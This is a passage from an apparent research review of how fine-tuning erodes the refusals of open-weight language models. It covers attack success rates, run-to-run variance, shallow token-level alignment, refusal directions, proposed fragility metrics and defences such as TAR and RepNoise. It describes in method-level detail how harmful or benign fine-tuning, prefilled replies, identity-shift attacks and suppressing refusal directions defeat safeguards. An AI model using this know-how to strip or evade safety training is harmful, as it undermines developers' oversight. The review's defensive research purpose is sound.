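The kind of safety data may matter as well as the amount. Hsiung and colleagues suspected that safeguards wear off faster when the safety examples resemble the later fine-tuning data. They compared two 7-billion-parameter models, one trained on the 5,000 safety examples most similar to Alpaca and the other on the 5,000 least similar. The models had nearly the same baseline, 7.0% and 6.7%, but scored 44.7% and 39.7% after fine-tuning on Alpaca. That fits the hypothesis, but when the sets had only 1,000 examples, a randomly chosen set did worse than both the most and the least similar sets, which the hypothesis doesn't predict.

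### Whether the results conflict

The three experiments agree more than they appear to. Guo and colleagues also found that more safety data was better than less, with the version given 10,000 extra examples ending with a lower ASR than the version given 256 in nine of the ten tests that used full fine-tuning or LoRA. Surprisingly, adding 256 examples often left a model less durable than adding none. But Meta had already given the released Llama model substantial safety training, so even the version with no extra examples was safety-trained.

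A small amount of extra safety training seems to have removed the last few harmful answers without making the safeguards more resistant to later fine-tuning. It may even have replaced some of the developer's safety training with a shallower tendency to refuse, though nobody has tested this explanation. Perin's and Hsiung's teams built the safeguards from scratch, so their training examples had no earlier safety training to disturb.

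Adding safety data can also change how helpful a model is. Perin and colleagues rated the helpfulness of their Llama versions from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 1.36 with 22,500 examples to 2.08 with 65,600. The version trained on more examples was also more durable, but that could come from longer training of any kind. A fair test would hold the total amount of training constant and vary the share devoted to refusal.

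More data didn't always help either. Perin and colleagues compared 22,500 with 65,600 examples on Llama-2 and Mistral, using three kinds of fine-tuning and models that all started with an ASR of 0%. More data gave a lower ASR in four of the six cases. The exceptions were Mistral after GSM8K, where the ASR was 12% with less data and 22% with more, and Llama-2 after an attack that trains the model to adopt a new identity, where it was 69% with less and 84% with more.

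### Released models under the same harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning different released models on the same harmless data tests the ranking question under milder conditions than TamperBench's worst-case attacks. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight released chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B both complied with 0.7% of harmful requests at the start. After LoRA fine-tuning on general instruction data, Llama complied with 34% to 59% and Qwen with 11% to 22%. Gemma-3-12B started at 7.3%, about ten times as high, but none of its 15 fine-tuned versions complied with more than 24%.

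Very weak refusal before fine-tuning still predicted high compliance afterward. Ministral-8B complied with 24.3% of harmful requests at the start and with up to 91.7% after fine-tuning. But among the models that started below 10%, the initial compliance rate predicted the later rate poorly.

The type of harmless data made a large difference. Training on Alpaca raised compliance by at least 10 points in every LoRA run on the seven models with a conventional architecture. Training on mathematics problems or medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after training on GSM8K mathematics problems, a weakness that testing with medical questions alone would have missed.

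In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the format of the answers in harmless training data affects how much fine-tuning weakens refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2 on harmless datasets and tested them on harmful requests with and without jailbreaks. Before fine-tuning, the attack success rate (ASR) with jailbreaks was 36.7% for Llama-3, 86.5% for Qwen2 and 93.8% for Mistral. After fine-tuning on medical questions, Llama-3's ASR rose to 95.8%, above Qwen2's 88.1%. Llama-3's increase was larger partly because the other models were already close to 100%. When the same medical answers were put into a structured, itemised format, Llama-3's ASR rose to only 70.3%. Fine-tuning on another harmless dataset, about Singapore's culture, lowered it to 29.0%.

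On the plain requests, by contrast, the models' initial order better predicted their order after fine-tuning. Mistral began with the highest ASR (16.0%, against 4.4% for Llama-3 and 4.1% for Qwen2) and still had the highest after fine-tuning on each of the four original datasets.

### How much a score varies between runs

Many of these comparisons depend on differences of a few points, and repeating the same fine-tuning can shift a score by that much. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) ran each recipe five times, changing only the random seed. Across 150 saved models made from Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, the results varied most for one Llama recipe, whose harmful-answer rate ranged from 73% to 82%.

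Cao and colleagues found a similar spread, but with larger extremes. The highest and lowest of three runs of the same model and dataset typically differed by 5 points, but the largest difference was 26 points. Perin and colleagues ran the identity attack three times on the Mistral model with 65,600 alignment examples and got ASRs of 68%, 0% and 42%. Fixing the seed may not remove this variation. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites work on image classifiers and small or fine-tuned language models in which runs with identical seeds still diverged, partly because the hardware carried out the calculations slightly differently.

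Testing also adds noise, because a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that asking only once misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. Fraser and colleagues found that repeated tests of one model varied more after fine-tuning than before, and the scores after fine-tuning matter most for measuring tamper resistance.

A rough calculation shows how large a difference has to be before it means much. If repeated runs of each model have a standard deviation of $s$, and a researcher averages $n$ runs per model, the standard error of the difference between two models is

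$$\text{SE} = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

With two runs per model, as in Guo and colleagues' experiment, the standard error of the difference between two models equals $s$, the standard deviation between runs. Cao and colleagues found a typical spread of 5 points across three runs, which implies that $s$ is about 3 points. A difference of less than 6 points, or two standard errors, is therefore weak evidence that the models differ. For a recipe as unstable as Cao and colleagues' worst case, the threshold would be about 30 points.

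By this standard, the 4-point difference after full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples between the released Qwen model and its version with 10,000 extra examples could easily be chance. Guo and colleagues also give two sets of results for Llama after fine-tuning on 100 randomly chosen Alpaca examples, and these differ by up to 4 points. The gaps of 26 and 28 points between the two strengthened Llama versions are much harder to attribute to chance, though a recipe as unstable as Cao and colleagues' worst case could produce them.

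The evidence for the exceptions to Perin and colleagues' main result also varies in strength. In the identity attack on Llama, the version with more alignment data did 15 points worse, with a standard error of about 5.5 across three runs of each version, so the reversal is probably real. For Mistral under the same attack, more data appeared to help by 12 points, but the standard error was about 21.

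Fraser and colleagues recommend repeated runs for any claim that one model is safer than another. They acknowledge that the computing budget for testing five models once might cover only one model tested five times.

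## What makes refusal fragile, and whether it can be measured in advance

Models that refuse every request on a benchmark can still differ widely in how well their refusals survive fine-tuning. Researchers have looked for the cause in the probabilities a model gives to each token of its reply, in its activations and in its weights. Finding it in any of these places would also suggest something to measure before anyone tampers with the model.

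### Refusals that depend on the opening words

Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's replies, according to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024). On the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, 96.1% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Even models without safety training seldom comply after such an opening, a pattern they learn in pretraining. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue. For the Gemma base model, the share fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

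This gives safety training a shortcut. If $h$ is a harmful answer to request $x$ and $h_1$ is its first token, then

$$\pi_\theta(h \mid x) = \pi_\theta(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Pushing the first factor close to zero makes the whole product small, even if the second stays close to 1. The usual training stages do little to lower the second factor. People who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning don't naturally write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model produces, and once those nearly always open with a refusal, the later tokens of a harmful answer hardly ever affect the reward.

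To find out whether real models take the shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base models at each position in a set of harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another:

$$D_k = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, h_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, h_{<k})\big).$$

For both Llama-2 and Gemma, the divergence was far higher at the first few tokens than later. After those tokens, the chat models continued a harmful answer much as the base models did. When a reply began with the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content 51.5% of the time.

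The same pattern helps explain why fine-tuning removes refusal so fast. Each training step changes a target token's probability most when the model gives that token a low probability, and in a safety-trained model those tokens are at the start of a harmful answer. When the team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The probabilities of the first few tokens changed the most.

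If refusal depends entirely on the opening token, extra refusal training adds some tamper resistance, but much less than the fall in harmful answers suggests. As a rough calculation, suppose one model opens with compliance 1% of the time and another only once in a million. Models compute token probabilities from scores on a logarithmic scale, where the first model is 4.6 units away from an even chance of complying and the second is 13.8 units away. The second model is ten thousand times less likely to comply but only three times as far from an even chance. On a benchmark of 330 requests, the first model would give about three harmful answers and the second would give none.

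Qi and colleagues also tested the explanation by fine-tuning models with an objective that strongly discouraged changes to the first five tokens of a response and only weakly discouraged changes to the rest. After fine-tuning on harmful examples with this objective, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an ASR of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. For Gemma, the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. Protecting the opening was enough to preserve most refusals. A company that runs a fine-tuning service could impose this objective on its customers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can use the ordinary one.

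In another experiment, the team trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 extra safety examples in which the reply begins harmfully and then switches to a refusal. When given the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, the new version produced harmful content 2.9% of the time, down from 51.5%. It also lost less of its safety than the original when fine-tuned on harmless data. Harmful fine-tuning still broke its safety, though in several cases less completely. The original model's attack success rate (ASR) on plain requests was already only 1.5%, so a standard refusal test could barely have detected the improvement. How a model continues a partly written harmful answer may therefore be a better indicator of its resistance to accidental tampering than its refusal rate is, but this evidence comes from two versions of one model.

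Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2023 and early 2024. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, but it cites Qi's 2024 paper for the claim. Guo and colleagues provide some newer support. They found that starting each reply with a fixed refusal phrase restored most of the refusals that Llama 3.1 had lost in fine-tuning.

### A few internal directions

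A model's activations at one layer are a list of several thousand numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in this space is a pattern of numbers that change together. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that refusal depended on one direction in each chat model studied. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but suppressing this direction effectively disabled their refusals. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

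A refusal test measures how reliably harmful requests activate a model's refusal mechanism. It doesn't measure whether anything else would stop the model from answering if that mechanism failed. A model that relies on one mechanism and a model with several independent safeguards can both refuse every request in the test.

Later research suggests that refusal is less simple than the 2024 title implies. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews two of the findings. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction that represents harmfulness from one that produces refusal, so a jailbroken model can still represent a request as harmful while answering it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found a different direction for each. Refusals on safety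 grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of tasks that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Removing directions also left several components of refusal in place.

Lee and colleagues tried a less extensive intervention on six models and found that the effective direction varied. In Qwen-2.5-7B, suppressing the direction from the 2024 paper lowered the refusal rate from 86% to 68%. In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing that direction had no effect, but suppressing another lowered the rate from 14% to 2%. Gemma-2-9B refused between 92% and 96% of requests whichever direction was suppressed. These differences matter for prediction because, if refusal were equally narrow in every model, narrowness could explain why refusals are generally fragile but not why some models resist tampering longer than others.

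### Recognising a harmful request and refusing it

Guo and colleagues think fine-tuning disrupts a late step between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. They base this on the ease of repair and on evidence from inside the model. "Late" here means in the last layers of the network, whereas Qi's team uses "depth" to mean position in the reply.

Guo's team first measured how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. For each block of weights, they computed an empirical Fisher matrix,

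$$\hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, g_i^{\top}, \qquad g_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is a harmful request and $y_i$ a refusal. Each eigenvector of $\hat F$ is a direction in which the weights could move. Its eigenvalue, often called the curvature or sharpness, indicates how strongly a small move in that direction affects the probability of refusing. For comparison, the team repeated the calculation with science questions and their correct answers.

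In the model before extra safety training, the strongest direction in each block accounted for 49.1% of the measured curvature for refusals and 27.1% for science questions. The five strongest directions together accounted for 65.7% and 51.6%. Refusal therefore depends on fewer directions, and a small change to the weights could disrupt it without much harm to scientific knowledge. But the difference is one of degree. By another estimate, about 8 directions mattered for refusals and 11 for science.

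Training on 10,000 extra safety examples reduced the largest eigenvalues for refusals by a factor of about 100 in most layers. The model still lost most of its refusals after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, even though a flatter model should be less sensitive to small changes.

Part of the flattening may reflect stronger refusals. The gradient $g_i$ shrinks as the probability of the refusal approaches 1, and the Fisher matrix multiplies the gradient by itself, so a tenfold smaller gradient gives a hundredfold smaller eigenvalue, which makes the model look flatter. Curvature measured on refusals may therefore repeat much of the information in the baseline score rather than provide independent evidence of resistance.

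After the harmless fine-tuning, sharpness in the last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals and only 1.2-fold for science questions. Refusals had become less probable, which could explain some of their rise in sharpness but not why the middle layers kept getting flatter. The change therefore seems to be concentrated near the output.

The team then examined the activations with a "logit lens", which shows what token a model would predict if its computation stopped at a given layer. In the safe model, refusal tokens overtook compliance tokens in the late layers. In the fine-tuned model, refusal tokens still gained strength from layer to layer, but compliance tokens rose earlier and ended higher. Fine-tuning had strengthened the tendency to comply without removing the tendency to refuse.

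Next, they ran the same harmful requests through both models and copied the activations at one layer from the safe model into the fine-tuned model. Let $m$ be the score of the strongest refusal token minus that of the strongest compliance token at the start of the reply. The effect of copying layer $\ell$ is

$$\text{Effect}(\ell) = \frac{m_{\text{patched at }\ell} - m_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{m_{\text{safe}} - m_{\text{fine-tuned}}}.$$

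Copying the final layer's activations restored 96.9% of the difference, and copying in the other direction made the safe model favour compliance. Guo and colleagues conclude that the final layer is the dominant cause of the change, but the result is weaker evidence for this than it appears. After the final layer, the model only rescales the activations and converts them into token scores. Copying them is therefore close to copying the answer, so it would restore most of the difference wherever in the network the damage had occurred. The effect also grew with depth, as it would if many layers each contributed a little.

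The ease of repair is better evidence that the models can still recognize harmful requests. Ten safety examples were enough after brief fine-tuning, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples. A model that could no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones would presumably need more. But the few examples may instead have taught the models to refuse nearly everything. The team's benchmarks after the repair wouldn't reveal this, because they test knowledge and reading comprehension.

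If the account is right, refusals are easy both to remove and to restore because a small change near the output can tip the balance either way. The margin between the two tendencies would be a natural candidate for predicting resistance, since it can keep growing after the refusal rate reaches 100%. Guo and colleagues used the margin to explain damage that had already happened in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, but did not test whether it could predict damage in advance.

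### The Geometric Fragility Score

A useful forecast must come from the untouched model. It must also predict the results of tampering better than the refusal rate, which is cheaper to measure. Lee and colleagues designed the Geometric Fragility Score (GFS) to complement refusal tests in this way. They ran 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts through a chat model and its base model and compared the activations. For a model with $L$ layers,

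$$\text{GFS} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\ell}{L}\; |d_\ell|\; \big(1 - |\cos(v_\ell, r_\ell)|\big).$$

- $v_\ell$ is the direction in layer $\ell$ along which activations vary much more in the chat model than in the base model. It is meant to capture what post-training added.
- $d_\ell$ is the distance between the average harmful prompt and the average harmless prompt along $v_\ell$, measured in standard deviations.
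- $\ell/L$ gives later layers more weight.
- $r_\ell$ is the refusal direction from the 2024 paper. The last factor is 0 if $v_\ell$ lies exactly along it and 1 if the two are at right angles.

A high score is supposed to indicate fragility. A model scores high when its late layers strongly separate harmful from harmless prompts, but along a direction only weakly aligned with the known refusal direction. It isn't obvious why this should make refusals easier to remove, and the paper cautions that its results don't show that alignment with the refusal direction protects a model.

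To test the score, the team fine-tuned seven models on up to 200 harmless Alpaca examples using LoRA and measured compliance with 50 harmful requests. Five of the models met the paper's 10% limit on compliance before fine-tuning.

| Model | GFS | Compliance before | After 5 examples | After 10 | After 150 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 2.285 | 4% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
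| Qwen-2.5-14B | 1.899 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.670 | 0% | 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 1.468 | 4% | 2% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.315 | 2% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 68% |

Gemma had the lowest score and was the only model that did not fully comply after 200 examples. It complied with an average of 68% of requests across three runs, which ranged from 48% to 80%. The refusal rates could not have singled it out, because a difference of 2 percentage points is a single request. But a random ranking of the five models would also give the sturdiest the lowest score 20% of the time.

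The match also depends on looking only at the largest amount of fine-tuning. Gemma complied with every request at all tested amounts from 10 to 150 examples. It needed between 5 and 10 examples to reach 50% compliance, the same as the three Qwen models, and a later fall in compliance doesn't change that number. Only Tulu needed fewer examples. It had the highest score of the five, which fits the forecast, but this result comes from a single run.

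Gemma's resistance may well be real, since Zhang and colleagues' comparison of fine-tuning methods also found Gemma 2 the hardest of four models to tamper with by most methods. But that doesn't show that the GFS detected the reason. Three of the other four models in the GFS comparison belong to the Qwen family, and any measurement that happened to place Gemma at the right end of the range would have seemed to predict the outcome equally well.

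A better test would be to fine-tune three of the 16 models that Lee and colleagues scored, which scored lower than Gemma but were not fine-tuned. One of them, Mistral-Nemo-12B, scored only 0.160, about an eighth of Gemma's score. If it refuses harmful requests reliably before fine-tuning, its GFS implies that it should be much sturdier than Gemma. The paper describes its result as an association and "not a calibrated forecast".

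### Safety basins and VISAGE

*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined how refusals change when a model's weights move in a random direction. In Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna (a chat model built on Llama 2), the attack success rate (ASR) stayed near its original level for some distance and then rose abruptly. The paper calls the safe region a "safety basin". General ability declined gradually, with no flat region.

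In the basin picture, baseline refusal strength is the depth of the basin where the model sits, and tamper resistance depends on the model's distance from the edge. If the floor is flat, the depth is the same at any distance from the edge, so measuring baseline refusal strength does not help predict tamper resistance.

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern during real fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples and tracked how far its weights moved in the direction associated with training on harmful data. Much of the movement came early, when the model's safety rating fell only from about 5.0 to 4.0. The movement then slowed, but the rating dropped below 1.0. The paper's risk score rates individual training examples, so it can help someone choose safer data but doesn't compare the resistance of different models.

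Peng and colleagues turned the basin into a measure called VISAGE. If $S(\alpha)$ is the ASR after moving the weights a distance $\alpha$ in a random direction, then

$$\text{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha \sim \mathcal{U}(-0.5,\,0.5)}\big[\,100 - S(\alpha)\,\big], \qquad S(\alpha) < 100,$$

averaged over three directions. Higher scores are better. The condition on the right leaves out points where the model complies with everything, so the score reflects the average depth of the basin more than its width. The authors suggest width as a separate measure for future work, but width is closer to what tamper resistance requires.

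The VISAGE paper checked the score against actual tampering, but on only two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat (which scored 85.32) and Vicuna-7B (73.26). The table gives each model's attack success rate (ASR) on 520 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning on harmful examples.

| Model | VISAGE | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 85.32 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
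| Vicuna-7B | 73.26 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

The two models came out in the predicted order, but there was an even chance of that happening by luck. The differences between them are at most 4 points, and ten examples were enough to remove nearly all the safeguards of both. Ranking the models by ordinary refusal rate also gives the correct order, so the test provides no evidence that VISAGE adds anything to the refusal rate.

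A model's VISAGE score can depend on the system prompt as well as the weights. Removing the default system prompt lowered one Mistral model's score from 74.11 to 20.78. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the system prompt, so a score that relies on it overstates the protection.

A further weakness is the use of random directions, which are almost exactly at right angles to the path that fine-tuning takes. In a space of $n$ dimensions, the typical cosine between a random direction and any other is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, or roughly 0.00001 for a model with 7 billion weights. Peng and colleagues make the same point, and plot fine-tuning runs along the direction between the original and fine-tuned weights instead. Perin and colleagues mapped the ASR around one of their Llama-2 models in a plane that included the fine-tuning direction, and found a narrow valley that harmless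 fine-tuning could easily leave. A model can therefore keep refusing when its weights move far in almost any random direction, yet stop refusing after a small move in the fine-tuning direction.

### A ratio that needs the fine-tuned weights

The *LoX* paper by Perin and colleagues proposes another way to explain why some models lose more safety than others. Let $\Delta W_{\text{align}}$ be the change that safety training makes to a weight matrix and $\Delta W_{\text{ft}}$ the further change from fine-tuning. A standard decomposition identifies the $k$ directions that account for most of $\Delta W_{\text{align}}$, and $P_k$ projects a matrix onto them. The paper then defines

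$$R_{\text{align}} = \frac{\|P_k\,\Delta W_{\text{align}}\|}{\|\Delta W_{\text{align}}\|}, \qquad R_{\text{ft}} = \frac{\|P_k(\Delta W_{\text{align}} + \Delta W_{\text{ft}})\|}{\|\Delta W_{\text{align}} + \Delta W_{\text{ft}}\|}.$$

The ratio $R_{\text{ft}}/R_{\text{align}}$ indicates how much of the weight change still lies in the main safety directions after fine-tuning. The team compared it with real tampering in the four Llama-2 models that they had trained on different amounts of alignment data and then fine-tuned on mathematics. With $k = 10$, the ratio was 0.39 for the model with the least alignment data and 0.56 for the one with the most, which also kept its refusals best. The ratio may help explain the damage, but it can't predict it, because calculating $R_{\text{ft}}$ requires the fine-tuned weights. Anyone who has those can test directly whether the model still refuses.

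$R_{\text{ft}}$ is ambiguous even as an explanation, because it could partly reflect how much safety training a model received, which differed between the four models by design. Any large fine-tuning change that lies mostly outside the safety directions will lower the ratio, but will lower it less if safety training altered the weights more.

$R_{\text{align}}$, by contrast, is available before fine-tuning, though it also requires the base model's weights. The paper doesn't propose it as a forecast, but its published values allow a rough check. With $k = 10$, the values are 0.431, 0.406, 0.471 and 0.387 for the models in order of increasing alignment data. The model with the least concentrated safety change kept its refusals best, and ranking the models by $R_{\text{align}}$ gives the same order as ranking them by ASR after fine-tuning, except for one swapped pair. If the disputed ASR for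 the model with the least data is 33% and not 53%, the two orders match exactly. This pattern would fit the idea that safeguards confined to a few directions are easier to remove. But a random ordering of four models would have at most one swapped pair one time in six, and nobody chose this test in advance.

### Clusters of safe and unsafe prompts

Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Refusals*, introduce the Alignment Quality Index (AQI), which measures how clearly a model's activations separate safe from unsafe text. It combines two standard measures of clustering:

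$$\text{AQI} = \lambda\,\frac{1}{\text{XBI}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{CHI}, \qquad \lambda = 0.5 \text{ by default}.$$

The Xie–Beni index (XBI) is low when clusters are compact and their centres are far apart. The Calinski–Harabasz index (CHI) is high when the variation between clusters is large relative to the variation within them. A high AQI therefore means that safe and unsafe text form two distinct groups inside the model.

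The main validation compares the AQI with behavioural ratings from G-Eval, in which GPT-4 grades helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Across four conditions based on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the AQI was 0.85, 0.78, 0.65 and 0.40, and the corresponding G-Eval ratings were 0.82, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.42. The close agreement suggests that the AQI tracks how well a model behaves in its current state. This is a reason to doubt that it can forecast tamper resistance, since a measure that merely reproduces the behavioural scores will miss whatever they miss.

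Borah and colleagues did test one case of tampering. They fine-tuned the model with an AQI of 0.85 on ShareGPT, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. Its G-Eval rating fell only from 0.83 to 0.82, while its AQI fell to 0.68. They interpret this as a loss of internal safety structure that did not yet show in the behavioural ratings. That is possible, but they measured the drop after fine-tuning and did not predict it from the untouched model's AQI.

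The index is also hard to use for comparing models, which a developer choosing between two releases would need to do. Borah and colleagues warn that the same score can mean different things in models with different architectures. They also acknowledge that differences in topic or wording could produce clusters that have nothing to do with safety. This risk is considerable with their prompts. The safe ones come from an academic knowledge test and the unsafe ones from collections of harmful requests and hate speech, so a model could separate them by subject matter alone.

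The ShareGPT result might still help a company monitor a single model across updates. But a lower AQI would be an early warning only if it predicted a faster loss of refusals under further fine-tuning, which the experiment did not test.

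## Training models to resist tampering

Extra refusal training makes refusals last somewhat longer at best, so some researchers have tried to train for tamper resistance directly. Ordinary safety training lowers $H(M, a, 0)$, the model's harmfulness before any tampering. Tamper-resistance training aims to lower $H(M, a, c)$, its harmfulness after an attack that uses resources $c$. In principle, it could do so without changing $H(M, a, 0)$.

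### How TAR works

One prominent method is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The developer rehearses attacks during training and adjusts the model until they fail:

1. Give the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or training that scrambles its internal representation of a dangerous subject.
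2. Copy the model and attack the copy by fine-tuning it for up to 64 steps.
3. Measure how harmful the copy has become, using examples that were not part of the attack.
4. Work out what change to the weights would make the attacked copy less harmful, and apply that change to the original weights.
5. In the same update, include a term that preserves the model's ordinary ability.
6. Discard the copy and return to step 2.

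Tamirisa and colleagues repeated this loop 750 times to protect against the recovery of dangerous knowledge and 100 times to protect refusals. The full objective is

$$\min_\theta \;\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] \;+\; \lambda_{\text{retain}}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The first term is the harm measured after a simulated attack, averaged over several kinds of attack. The second preserves ability:

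$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \|h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2\big].$$

Here $x$ is harmless text, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual error in predicting the next token, and $h$ is the model's activations, which should stay close to those of the model before the simulated attacks began ($\theta_0$). The two weights $\lambda$ balance resistance against ability.

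Step 4 uses an approximation, because an attack is a long chain of updates and tracing how each one depends on the starting weights would take far too much computation. TAR writes the attacked weights as $\theta + \Delta$ and treats the displacement $\Delta$ as fixed. It then uses the direction that would improve the attacked copy as an estimate of the direction that would improve the original.

The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ also mattered. When the team maximised the attacker's own training error, the error was high only for the first few steps of the attack and then fell. For dangerous knowledge, they instead rewarded the attacked copy for being uncertain about the next token, which eventually kept the attacker's error high throughout the simulated attack. For refusals, they used direct preference optimisation to reward the copy for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

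### One stage for the baseline, another for resistance

Tamirisa and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark that serves as a proxy for knowledge useful in building weapons. Random guessing scores 25%. They also trained versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with one stage of TAR left out. The table shows the biosecurity results, with scores after tampering averaged over many fine-tuning attacks. General knowledge is the MMLU score before tampering, excluding related subjects.

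| Version | Biosecurity before | Biosecurity after | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| Initial safeguard only | 27.3% | 61.6% | 59.7% |
| Simulated attacks only | 47.3% | 35.5% | 62.5% |
| Both stages (TAR) | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

The initial safeguard accounts for most of the low score before tampering, and the simulated attacks account for nearly all of the low score afterwards. A developer could therefore produce a model that scores low before tampering but not after. In tests of the untouched models alone, the version with only the initial safeguard would have looked slightly safer than full TAR, but it recovered 34 points under attack, compared with 7 for TAR.

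The version trained only on simulated attacks scored lower after tampering than before, so fine-tuning meant to restore its knowledge seems to have damaged it instead. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that when TAR keeps dangerous knowledge low after an attack, general knowledge is low too. They argue that keeping the model useful is the attacker's responsibility. The utility constraint supports this argument, since an attack that ruins the model does not count as successful. But an honest user whose data includes some of the restricted subject could also ruin the model. Fine-tuning on unrelated material worked better. Economics texts raised the biosecurity-protected model's economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its biosecurity score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

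TAR also makes the model less capable before anyone tampers with it. Reducing $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ from 4 to 1 raised the general knowledge score from 54.7% to 62.5%, but it also raised the biosecurity score after tampering from 35.2% to 39.9%.

### When the two properties move in opposite directions

Tamirisa and colleagues compared TAR's refusals with those of an ordinary safety-trained model and three defended ones. They measured the attack success rates (ASRs) below using jailbreak prompts with HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The ASRs after tampering are averages over five fine-tuning attacks. The MT-Bench scores rate conversation on a scale up to 10 and are for the models before tampering.

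| Model | ASR before | ASR after | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with representation rerouting | 1.4% | 84.8% | 8.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 14.7% | 72.5% | 8.1 |
| Llama-2-7B with representation noising | 18.8% | 74.5% | 6.2 |
| Zephyr-7B with R2D2 | 25.0% | 78.3% | 6.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR | 31.4% | 63.9% | 6.3 |

R2D2 and representation rerouting are defences against jailbreak prompts. Rerouting pushes the model's internal representations of harmful requests away from their original form. It produced the safest model before tampering and the most harmful one afterwards, while TAR did the reverse. Tampering exactly reversed the safety ranking of the three models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

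The comparison shows that a model with a very low ASR before tampering can lose almost all its refusals afterward. It does not imply that stronger refusal causes weaker resistance, because three models' rankings on the two properties would be reversed by chance one time in six, and the methods had different aims. Tamirisa and colleagues say that ASR before tampering was not a priority for them, and they suggest combining TAR with a strong ordinary safeguard such as rerouting.

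TAR's advantage of 8.6 points over the undefended Llama model is also modest, and tamper resistance may not account for all of it. TAR lowered the conversation score by 1.8, and a less capable model may fail to give a harmful answer even when it does not refuse.

TAR's effect on baseline refusal depends on the benchmark. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained their own TAR version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it without any attack. On HarmBench, it gave harmful answers to 29% of requests, compared with 7% for the undefended model. On two other benchmarks, its rates were 5% and 4%, compared with 13% and 5% for the undefended model.

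### Representation noising

A cleaner case of raising resistance alone comes from Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*. Their method, RepNoise, doesn't simulate attacks. It tries to destroy the internal information that an attacker would build on, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}.$$

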